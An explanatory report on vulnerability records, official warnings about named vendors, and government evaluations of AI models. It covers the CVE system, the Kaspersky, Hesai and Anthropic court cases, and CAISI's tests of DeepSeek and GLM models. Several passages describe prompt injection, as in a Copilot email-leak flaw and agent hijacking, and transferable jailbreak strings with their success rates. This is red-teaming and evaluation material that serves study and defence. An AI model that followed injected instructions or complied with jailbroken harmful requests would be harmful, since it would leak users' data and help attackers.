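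A silent patch hides a flaw mainly from the customers who need to install the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. Vendors sometimes defend silence on the grounds that an announcement helps attackers, but this defence was weak even before AI made the comparison easier. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that attackers may now find it more efficient to automate such comparisons than to look for unknown flaws.

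Even when a vendor publishes a record, it usually writes the record itself and chooses which product to name. In September 2023 Google published CVE-2023-4863 as a flaw in its Chrome browser, but the faulty code was in libwebp, a free image library that other browsers and many apps also used. The record named only Chrome, so people who checked it for other affected software found no warning, even though these products shared the same code, unlike the infant sleepers, which each company designed separately. Two weeks later Google issued a second record for the library, withdrew it as a duplicate and widened the first one.

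The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went to the other extreme when they became a CNA in 2024. They assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix, reasoning that nearly any bug in the kernel might be exploitable. This makes their CVE count very high, and comparing it with that of a vendor that assigns numbers more sparingly would be as misleading as ranking carmakers by their raw crash reports.

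Finders can also fall behind on disclosure. In May 2026, Anthropic opened a public ledger of flaws that Claude had found, including those from the Mythos project. The Next Web reported that, by VulnCheck's count, the ledger never grew beyond its first 1,611 entries, although Claude had reported 23,019 findings, and more than 150 flaws had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. The missing entries may include false alarms and flaws that maintainers are still fixing. Outsiders can't tell, a common problem when the organisation that holds the evidence also keeps the record.

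### Keeping the records current

A good CVE record gives a range of affected versions, so that a scanner can compare it with the software on a company's machines. For Log4Shell, the range ended at 2.14.1, with exceptions for a few older versions that Apache had also fixed. A record's status can also change, for example to "rejected" if the flaw turns out not to exist or the record duplicates another.

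The range covers Log4j but not the thousands of products that contain it, and some of those never use the faulty part. Their makers can publish a "not affected" statement in a standard format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), with a reason, such as that the program never runs the vulnerable code. The other VEX statuses are "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". From April to July 2026, the CVE Program also tested a way for suppliers to add their own data to existing records (*CVE Announce*, 2026). However, makers have an obvious interest in declaring their products "not affected", and few customers can check. None of the drug, vehicle or Mythos warnings had a comparable way to clear a product that belonged to the class but did not share the hazard.

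The number of records has grown much faster than the staff who maintain them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. A backlog began building up in early 2024, and NIST could not clear it in 2025 even though it processed nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026).

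In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every flaw. It now prioritizes flaws on CISA's exploited list and those in certain critical software or software that federal agencies use, SecurityWeek (2026) reported. It moved unprocessed records from before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitter had already scored, so for many flaws the only score in the record is now the vendor's rating of its own product. The change is understandable, because most flaws are never exploited, but it removed an independent check as vendors' records were becoming more numerous.

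The pressure has increased since then. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the volume to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) says part of the growth comes from older flaws that CNAs are only now recording and from open-source projects that nobody had examined closely before. A rising count therefore doesn't show that software is getting worse.

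The system nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it would add no new CVEs after 16 April. CPO Magazine noted that the lapse could also have ended the CWE list, so the product records and the class records depended on the same contract. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, and CISA and MITRE later renegotiated it to remove the looming expiry, according to Brumfield (2026).

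Critics still dislike the dependence on one government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue that other countries would help to fund. CISA has argued, correctly, that private owners would face conflicts of interest, but that is not an argument against shared public funding. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of records. The plan suggests metrics such as how often a record needs correcting after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines, according to Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026).

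### AI flaws that fit the system, and those that do not

The CVE system works well enough for ordinary software built around an AI model. In June 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and leak the recipient's data. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it is reading as instructions from its user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and could use the record mainly to learn what had happened.

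Flaws in a model's own behaviour are harder to record, first because it is difficult to identify the exact version involved. A developer who receives a report about Claude needs to know the model, the release, the mode it was running in, whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product, and sometimes the country. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting forms and found that most ask only for the model's name. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes giving separate, digitally signed version numbers to a system's training code, the code that runs it, its trained parameters and its settings. That would solve the problem for a company that runs its own model, but users of a hosted model would still depend on the developer to tell them when a filter or a hidden instruction had changed.

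It is also unclear when a model is fixed. Suppose an attack works 66% of the time and extra training reduces this to 3%. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. "Affected" and "fixed" are the wrong words for such a model, and a useful record would have to give the success rate, the number of attempts and the test that produced them.

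The same weakness often appears in models from different companies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply with harmful requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models they could not inspect. The attack succeeded on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but on only 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2. It probably carried over because companies train their models on similar text with similar methods. Because success rates can differ this much, someone has to test each model before putting it on a list.

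Under the CVE rules, products that share faulty code can share one number, as products using Log4j did. Flaws that different companies can fix independently get separate numbers. If a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, works on five companies' models, it would therefore need five product records and one class entry to connect them. MITRE has begun adding such class entries. In 2024 it added one for failing to separate untrusted text from a model's instructions and another for failing to check a model's output.

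Older CWE labels can group together flaws that need quite different fixes. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of flaws in applications that let a model make decisions, gives the example of "Incorrect Authorization". The label covers both a program that skips a check the model was supposed to make and a program that accepts the model's approval when a human was supposed to give it. The study therefore sorted flaws by how they happened instead of by their CWE labels.

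Longpre and colleagues designed a common form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and a reporter can send the result to several developers, government agencies and databases at once. This would help with flaws that recur across companies, because there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. But FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't take the place of a permanently numbered public catalogue. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate volunteer project, does number its entries, though no regulator attaches deadlines to them. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

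Many companies would have to change their rules before any such form could work. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaking only 27% and hallucination 17%. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks can truthfully report that it has no open vulnerabilities of that kind.

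### Why a capability has no patch

The Mythos warnings were about its ability to find flaws in software, and it was working as intended when it did so. A CVE record for this ability would have no "fixed version" to list. CISA could not add the ability to its list of exploited vulnerabilities either, because a flaw needs a clear remedy to qualify.

Security agencies face the same problem with ordinary software such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a company's defences. Criminals have used stolen copies for years to move through networks they have broken into. Agencies often name it in their warnings, and MITRE lists it in a catalogue of attackers' tools and techniques that is separate from the CVE list. It has also had CVE records, but for mistakes in its own code, such as CVE-2022-39197, which the maker fixed with an update. Criminals could still use the updated version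 to attack other people.

A jailbreak that defeats a hosted AI model's safeguards is closer to the mistake in Cobalt Strike's code. The developer can partly fix it, and a record could identify the release and the test result. The hacking ability that the safeguards restrict is closer to Cobalt Strike's purpose. A developer could train a model to be worse at hacking, but that would also make it worse at helping defenders.

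Defenders can repair the software that such a model would attack. In its notice of the June directive, CISA (2026) gave attackers' use of AI as one reason for urgency but named no particular model. The products that agencies had to act on by name were the vulnerable programs. When CISA listed a flaw in Gitea, a program for storing source code, on 25 August 2026, agencies had until 28 August to fix it, whichever model an attacker might be using.

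## Kaspersky and other named vendors in court: what agencies may say

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which now includes CISA, ordered agencies to remove all products made by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. DHS did not point to a defect in any of them, whereas CISA could point to a flaw in the code when it told agencies to fix Gitea. Kaspersky went to court over the order, and later over a public warning in Germany, and lost in both countries.

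### The US order of 2017

DHS relied on the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 to order agencies to remove Kaspersky products, according to Venable's *Kaspersky Labs and DHS' Authority to Blacklist a Brand Name* (2018). Agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin it. DHS argued that antivirus software has deep access to a computer, that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law could compel the company to help. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

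Congress extended the ban to the whole federal government that December. Kaspersky challenged the order and the statute in separate suits. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both suits in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2018), reasoning that the government must be able to "act swiftly against perceived threats".

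The D.C. Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington, agreed. It asked whether the ban resembled historical punishments, whether it reasonably served another purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish. In a passage that SecurityWeek quoted, the court found that protecting federal computers was a good enough purpose and that the complaint did not plausibly show a punitive motive. The suit over the DHS order failed because cancelling the order would have achieved nothing while the statute remained in force.

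The danger lay in what Russia might make Kaspersky do later, so the judges did not have to decide whether the company had ever helped Russian spies. Inspecting the code could not rule out that danger, because an antivirus program downloads updates constantly and a later update could make a clean copy harmful.

Kaspersky put its sales to federal agencies at less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its US sales. The order itself therefore cost it almost nothing, but the retailers Best Buy and Office Depot stopped selling its software the same month. The US Commerce Department did not ban sales of Kaspersky software to the general public until 2024.

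### The German warning of 2022

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised the public to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. BSI (2022) wrote that a Russian IT company could attack its customers, be forced to do so, or be hacked and used as a tool without its knowledge. This reasoning applies to any Russian software maker, but BSI named only Kaspersky. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) wrote that Kaspersky's market share was probably around 10% and noted that BSI had no proof of a concrete threat from its products.

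Section 7 of the BSI Act allowed BSI to name a product and its maker if it had sufficient indications of danger from a security gap. Kaspersky objected that BSI had found no technical flaw and had acted for political reasons. The administrative court in Cologne ruled that antivirus software has such deep access to a system that it is a security gap whenever people can no longer trust its maker, so BSI did not need to find a technical flaw.

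The Cologne court ruled on 1 April, eleven days after Kaspersky applied, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected an appeal on 28 April, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. The Münster judges relied on the conduct of Russia's military and intelligence services and its threats against Germany (B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI*). The constitutional court then refused to hear Kaspersky's complaint because the company had not yet pursued its case through the ordinary courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022)). All three decisions came from urgent proceedings, so none tested BSI's evidence at a full trial. NHTSA, by contrast, must prove a defect if a carmaker fights a recall order.

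Members of parliament later asked why BSI had not also warned about Protelion, a smaller company with Russian links. The government told the Bundestag that BSI knew of no plans to use its product in the federal administration and had seen no need for a deeper examination.

### Wine, vehicle lifts and expiry dates

The German constitutional court had set out the basic rules for such warnings in its 2002 Glykol decision. In 1985 the authorities found diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical, in wine on sale in Germany. The federal health ministry published a list of contaminated wines and their bottlers, with a note that other bottles of the same description might be clean. Bottlers complained that the list violated their freedom to do business.

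The court rejected the complaints. It held that the government may publish information that hurts a company if the subject is within the government's responsibilities and the information is accurate and factual in tone. The government may publish before it is certain if it has checked as carefully as it can and tells readers what is still in doubt. If the information turns out to be wrong, the government must stop spreading it and correct it.

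In 2018 the same court held that a law requiring authorities to publish food-safety violations needed a time limit. Section 13 of the revised BSI Act now sets a similar limit, requiring BSI to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger.

Kaspersky invoked this rule in January 2026. *Kaspersky-Warnung*, a set of emails from Michels, the company's European public affairs director, quoted the minutes of a BSI leadership meeting from the previous month. One division head had argued that the facts had not changed since 2022 and that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason. BSI may properly keep a warning because the facts are unchanged, if it has checked them, but not to avoid awkward questions about an old decision.

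Kaspersky's own case has weaknesses too. Michels stressed that no incident had confirmed BSI's fears in nearly four years, but Russia could still force the company to act in the future. Michels also wrote that some firms had suffered ransomware attacks after switching vendors. Without figures for firms that stayed with Kaspersky, this does not show that switching made anyone less safe. BSI's Q&A page marks the original warning as archived, but its introduction still describes the agency as warning against the software, so customers may not know whether the warning still applies.

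EU law can also make a government liable for what one official says. In 2001 a Finnish ministry official said on television that vehicle lifts made by the Italian company AGM-COS.MET were dangerous. The lifts carried the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU safety rules. Products with the mark can normally be sold throughout the EU, and a government that considers one dangerous has to restrict it through a set procedure and inform the European Commission.

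In its 2007 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that Finland could be responsible for the remarks if viewers would reasonably take them for the government's position. Relevant factors included whether the official had authority in that field, whether he made clear that he was speaking only for himself, and whether the ministry quickly corrected the impression. If the remarks were attributable to Finland, they were an unlawful obstacle to trade, and AGM could seek damages. An agency that wants to name a CE-marked product therefore needs to control what its officials say in interviews as well as what it publishes. The EU's AI Act has a comparable procedure for AI systems that present a risk.

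### What US agencies must do first, and who pays for mistakes

The CPSC, which issued the infant sleeper warnings, works under unusually strict rules. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies when the public could readily identify a product's manufacturer from a statement. The agency must normally give the manufacturer at least 15 days to comment, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the agency intends to publish information that the manufacturer disputes, it must give further notice, and the manufacturer can ask a court to block publication. The agency can shorten these periods when public health requires it. If it publishes something inaccurate, it must publish a correction as prominently as the original.

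A class warning avoids most of this procedure unless the class is so small that the description identifies the maker. The CPSC therefore has a reason to describe a class even when it knows which brand worries it most. The delay in naming the brand can leave parents using a dangerous product for longer. Consumer Reports linked the Rock 'n Play to 32 deaths partly through data that the CPSC had released by mistake, and Fisher-Price recalled the product a few days later.

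The procedure does not always end in agreement. In April 2021 the CPSC warned people with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading. Eighteen days later it recalled the treadmill and apologised for its first response.

Most US agencies face no equivalent of section 6(b), and a company harmed by a mistaken warning can rarely get damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but it excludes claims for libel, slander and misrepresentation, as well as claims based on officials' policy judgments. In 2008 the FDA warned consumers about certain types of tomato during a salmonella outbreak that investigators later traced mainly to peppers. Seaside Farm, a tomato grower in South Carolina, sued over $15 million in lost revenue. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim in 2016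 because deciding when to warn the public was a judgment for the FDA to make. The FDA had warned about a class of product without naming any farm, but innocent producers still lost sales and had to bear the loss so that the agency could act quickly.

Courts can cancel an agency's decision if it has legal consequences, but they usually hold that publicity has none. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit declined to review a federal guide that steered buyers away from some asbestos respirators the government had certified. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn had argued in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) that agencies should adopt rules on publicity because courts offered so little protection. In 2011 Nathan Cortez found that few agencies had done so, although press releases could by then spread much faster.

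A company has a stronger case if the label also takes away a legal right, which US courts call "stigma-plus". The Chinese company Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won on this doctrine in August 2026. The Pentagon had put it on a list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some government contracts and funding. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, according to 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026). Even a company that wins in court can keep the label for a long time. Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. The drone maker DJI also won a fresh review that month but stayed on the same list, as Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports.

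### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that he could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

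Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Lin explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government stopped relying on the memo's warning. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

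Only distrust remained, which the government attributed partly to Anthropic's criticism of it in the press. Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have received notice. The statute in that case, section 3252, concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which Lin distinguished from an open dispute over contract terms. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, but law firms had already suggested that military contractors reconsider their relationship with the company.

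On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it can shape what the Pentagon's future systems will refuse to do. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

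The two judges in the majority accepted that the Pentagon had acted before hearing from Anthropic. They considered any error harmless because the company had later responded and Hegseth had refused to change his mind. In Hesai's case, the same court had declined to assume that a response would make no difference.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 Act was aimed at deceptive sabotage. On the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar argument. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but the worry is reasonable because many software licences restrict how customers may use a product.

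On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Based on three major cases since 2018, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to rehear it. Unless the full court intervenes, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 Act, even though Lin set aside the designation under section 3252.

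| Action | Direct effect | Official reason | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order and statute against Kaspersky, 2017 | Loss of federal customers | Russia could exploit the software | Suits dismissed |
| BSI warning about Kaspersky, 2022 | None, since users could ignore it | Nobody could rely on a maker exposed to Russian pressure | Upheld in urgent proceedings |
| Pentagon listing of Hesai, 2024 | Loss of access to some contracts and funding | Alleged military links | Pentagon must reconsider; Hesai stays listed |
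| Designation of Anthropic under section 3252, 2026 | Exclusion from defence contracts | Anthropic might sabotage its models | Set aside |
| Designation of Anthropic under the 2018 Act, 2026 | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Anthropic could restrict how Claude works | Upheld 2–1; rehearing requested |

BSI and the Pentagon both cited a loss of trust. BSI was concerned about what a foreign government might force a company to do, whereas Lin found that the Pentagon's distrust was based largely on what Anthropic had said in public. An agency that names a vendor it distrusts should therefore be able to cite facts that would worry it about any vendor in the same position.

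The Pentagon's designations were procurement sanctions, which determine whether a government will buy from a company. A safety warning describes a hazard to users, who usually decide for themselves how to respond. A hospital could not have learned from either designation whether Claude was safe for its patients. This distinction is easy to miss in a headline. By May 2026, a bank could have read that Anthropic was a national security risk because it restricted its AI too much, and also that Anthropic's AI was a security risk because of its hacking ability.

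### A warning as evidence

A warning with no legal force can still matter years later in an injury lawsuit. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must usually show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger. An official warning that names the product makes it hard for the manufacturer to claim it didn't know.

US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. A plaintiff can avoid that rule by using an official warning only to show that the company had notice of the hazard. To prove that the hazard is real, the plaintiff can rely on an exception for findings from official investigations, unless the other side shows that the findings are untrustworthy. For that purpose, a warning based on an agency's own tests would be more useful than one based on companies' claims, as Cal-CSIC's was. Congress has barred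 the NTSB's accident reports from damages suits so that its investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

A warning can also be used against the companies that receive it, because it puts them on notice. If criminals broke into a bank through a flaw it had left unpatched for months after OSFI's email, customers could cite the email as evidence that the bank knew it had less time to patch. Anthropic could cite it to argue that the bank was partly to blame. Taylor Wessing pointed out that German law did not specify how companies should respond to the Kaspersky warning, so a manager who kept the software had to decide alone and might later have to justify the decision.

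Drug makers have argued that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state-law claims that they should have given a stronger warning. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), brought by a musician who had lost part of an arm after an injection, because Wyeth could have strengthened the drug's FDA-approved label without waiting for permission. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the makers of generic drugs won because they must copy the brand-name label and cannot add warnings of their own. *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) narrowed the defence for brand-name drugs. A manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA replied that it would not approve the change.

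These cases offer AI developers little protection. None of the bodies that warned about Mythos approves the wording of developers' safety information or prevents developers from adding to it. Like Wyeth, a developer that told customers only what an agency had said could be held liable for not saying more, because it was free to do so.

### Whether a class warning gives every developer notice

Asbestos litigation suggests that a company cannot ignore a danger just because nobody has named its product. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to follow the research and test their own products. Each knew its insulation contained asbestos, so studies of the material were relevant to all of them.

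AI developers may have more room to argue, since they may not know whether their model belongs to the class. Applied to OpenAI and GPT-5.5, the reasoning in *Borel* would probably lead to different answers for different documents:

| Document from 2026 | Notice to OpenAI about GPT-5.5? |
| --- | --- |
| OSFI's email, 29 April | No, unless somebody passed it on, because OSFI sent it privately to banks and insurers |
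| APRA's letter, 30 April | Probably, because it covered "high capability" models and GPT-5.5 was one of the best |
| UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, 30 April | Yes, because it reported tests of GPT-5.5 itself |
| ESRB's warning, published 7 July | Yes, because those tests had already shown that GPT-5.5 could take over a simulated network |

The developer of a mid-range model would have a much better excuse. It could argue that the ESRB's definition was vague and that nobody had tested its model. A court might still ask why the developer had not run the tests itself. The excuse would be weakest for a company that advertised its model as a rival to Mythos.

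Even a clear warning gives notice only of the hazard it describes. A developer that reads a warning about hacking does not learn from it that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The plaintiff also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the person misusing the model is a criminal who wanted what the warning described.

### When a name can move a share price

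Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so an official who names the company may cost its investors money within minutes. Hesai said in its complaint that its share price fell sharply after the Pentagon listed it. Peloton's shares fell about 15% on the day of its recall, though investors were also reacting to the cost of refunds. Even the 0.6% average loss that Telang and Wattal found for software flaws would be $6 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

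A possible fall in a vendor's share price, however large, is a poor reason to withhold a true warning, because investors are not entitled to a price that depends on users' ignorance. But a larger fall makes a mistaken warning more expensive, and it also matters who hears a warning first. OSFI's April email reached banks, which trade shares, before the public could read it. If Anthropic had been listed at the time, some recipients could have sold its shares before the public knew that a regulator was worried. The email might not have counted as inside information, since much of what it said about Mythos was already public. An unpublished test result or a planned restriction would be more likely to count.

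EU law prohibits trading on precise, non-public information that is likely to significantly affect a share price, whether it comes from the company or from a regulator. US law is less settled. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, a consultant had told hedge fund traders in advance about changes to what Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, would pay for treatments. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned fraud convictions because an agency's confidential plans were not "property" under the statutes involved. Prosecutors might have succeeded under other laws, but a supervisor should not count on criminal law to stop its emails from moving the market.

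Advance notice to the developer creates a similar problem. If the company had fifteen days to correct errors, as section 6(b) provides, its staff would know about the warning before investors did. The agency could shorten the period, limit who sees the draft and publish after the stock market closes. A private letter to banks is harder to keep confidential because so many people receive it. The ECB avoided most of this risk in July by naming no developer and publishing its letter the day it was dated.

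## US government evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government and publishes the scores. Since 2025 its main subjects have been Chinese models. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency that also runs the National Vulnerability Database. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and mission in June 2025, according to NIST. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published all the evaluations discussed here as CAISI.

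A CAISI evaluation works as a named warning because it identifies a developer and a model version, reports their weaknesses and leaves buyers to decide whether to use the model. It can still reduce the vendor's sales. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI products before agencies purchase them.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

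On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

| Subject | Result for DeepSeek | US comparison |
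| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions | Average of the US frontier models tested |
| Openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | R1-0528 responded to 94% | 8% |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | US reference models |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | V3.1 trailed | The best US model solved over 20% more |
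| Cost at a similar level of performance | V3.1 cost more | One US model cost 35% less on average |

The 94% figure is the easiest for a buyer to use. A company that puts R1-0528 behind a public chat window can expect the model itself to stop very few determined users. The hijacking result is harder to apply because a ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Twelve times a rate of 0.5% is 6%, which is a nuisance, but twelve times 5% is 60%, which would make an agent with access to company email unusable.

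The propaganda test covered only the Chinese government's narratives, so it could not have detected a US model repeating the US government's narratives. The result also depends on the language of the question. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

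Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from the DeepSeek results, saying they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Results from three models made by one company can't support a claim about foreign AI in general. In July 2026 CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, and the model resisted all of them. A buyer who had read Lutnick's statement as a warning about all foreign AI would have expected GLM-5.2 to be vulnerable.

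### How test settings change a score

A test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by Japan's AI Safety Institute showed how much settings matter. The institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw for how far it gets in exploiting it. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

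The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Because the testers changed all three settings at once, they couldn't tell which one mattered. If an agency had published the first result, it would have reassured readers about a model that could write working attack code.

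CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed only one. With three independent attempts, a 40% chance of success becomes 78%. Criminals can also try more than once, so the higher figure may be more relevant to defence, but it isn't comparable with another model's single-attempt score.

CAISI took several steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for mistakes. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

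Safeguards are harder to compare. A US developer that hosts its own model usually adds filters that block some requests before they reach the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the US models with those filters off to measure what they could do, and with them on to measure what the public could get them to do. In both cases, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters. That comparison is right for a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, but may be wrong for a customer of Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test. In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, the closest match among the US models was gpt-oss, because anyone can download that too.

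GLM-5.2's refusals also varied with the form of the request. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten practical exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. A headline refusal rate could therefore have been high or low, depending on the type of request tested.

### Eight months behind, or two?

The choice of benchmarks made a similar difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put it level with US models about two months old, while CAISI put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5.

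To combine scores from different benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

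That average hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro solved about 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but on one set of mathematics problems they scored 96% and 99%. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, which is reasonable for tracking national progress, but the eight-month figure is of little use to a school looking for a mathematics tutor. To its credit, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also used non-public tests, which DeepSeek presumably could not have trained on.

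In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek cost more than a comparable US model, but it later found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Each finding relied on a comparison with a single US model, so neither supports a general claim about the prices of Chinese models.

### How long each report stayed current

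CAISI has usually taken about a month to publish a report on a model, and developers have often released a new model soon afterward. The table counts a report as current from its publication until the developer releases its next model.

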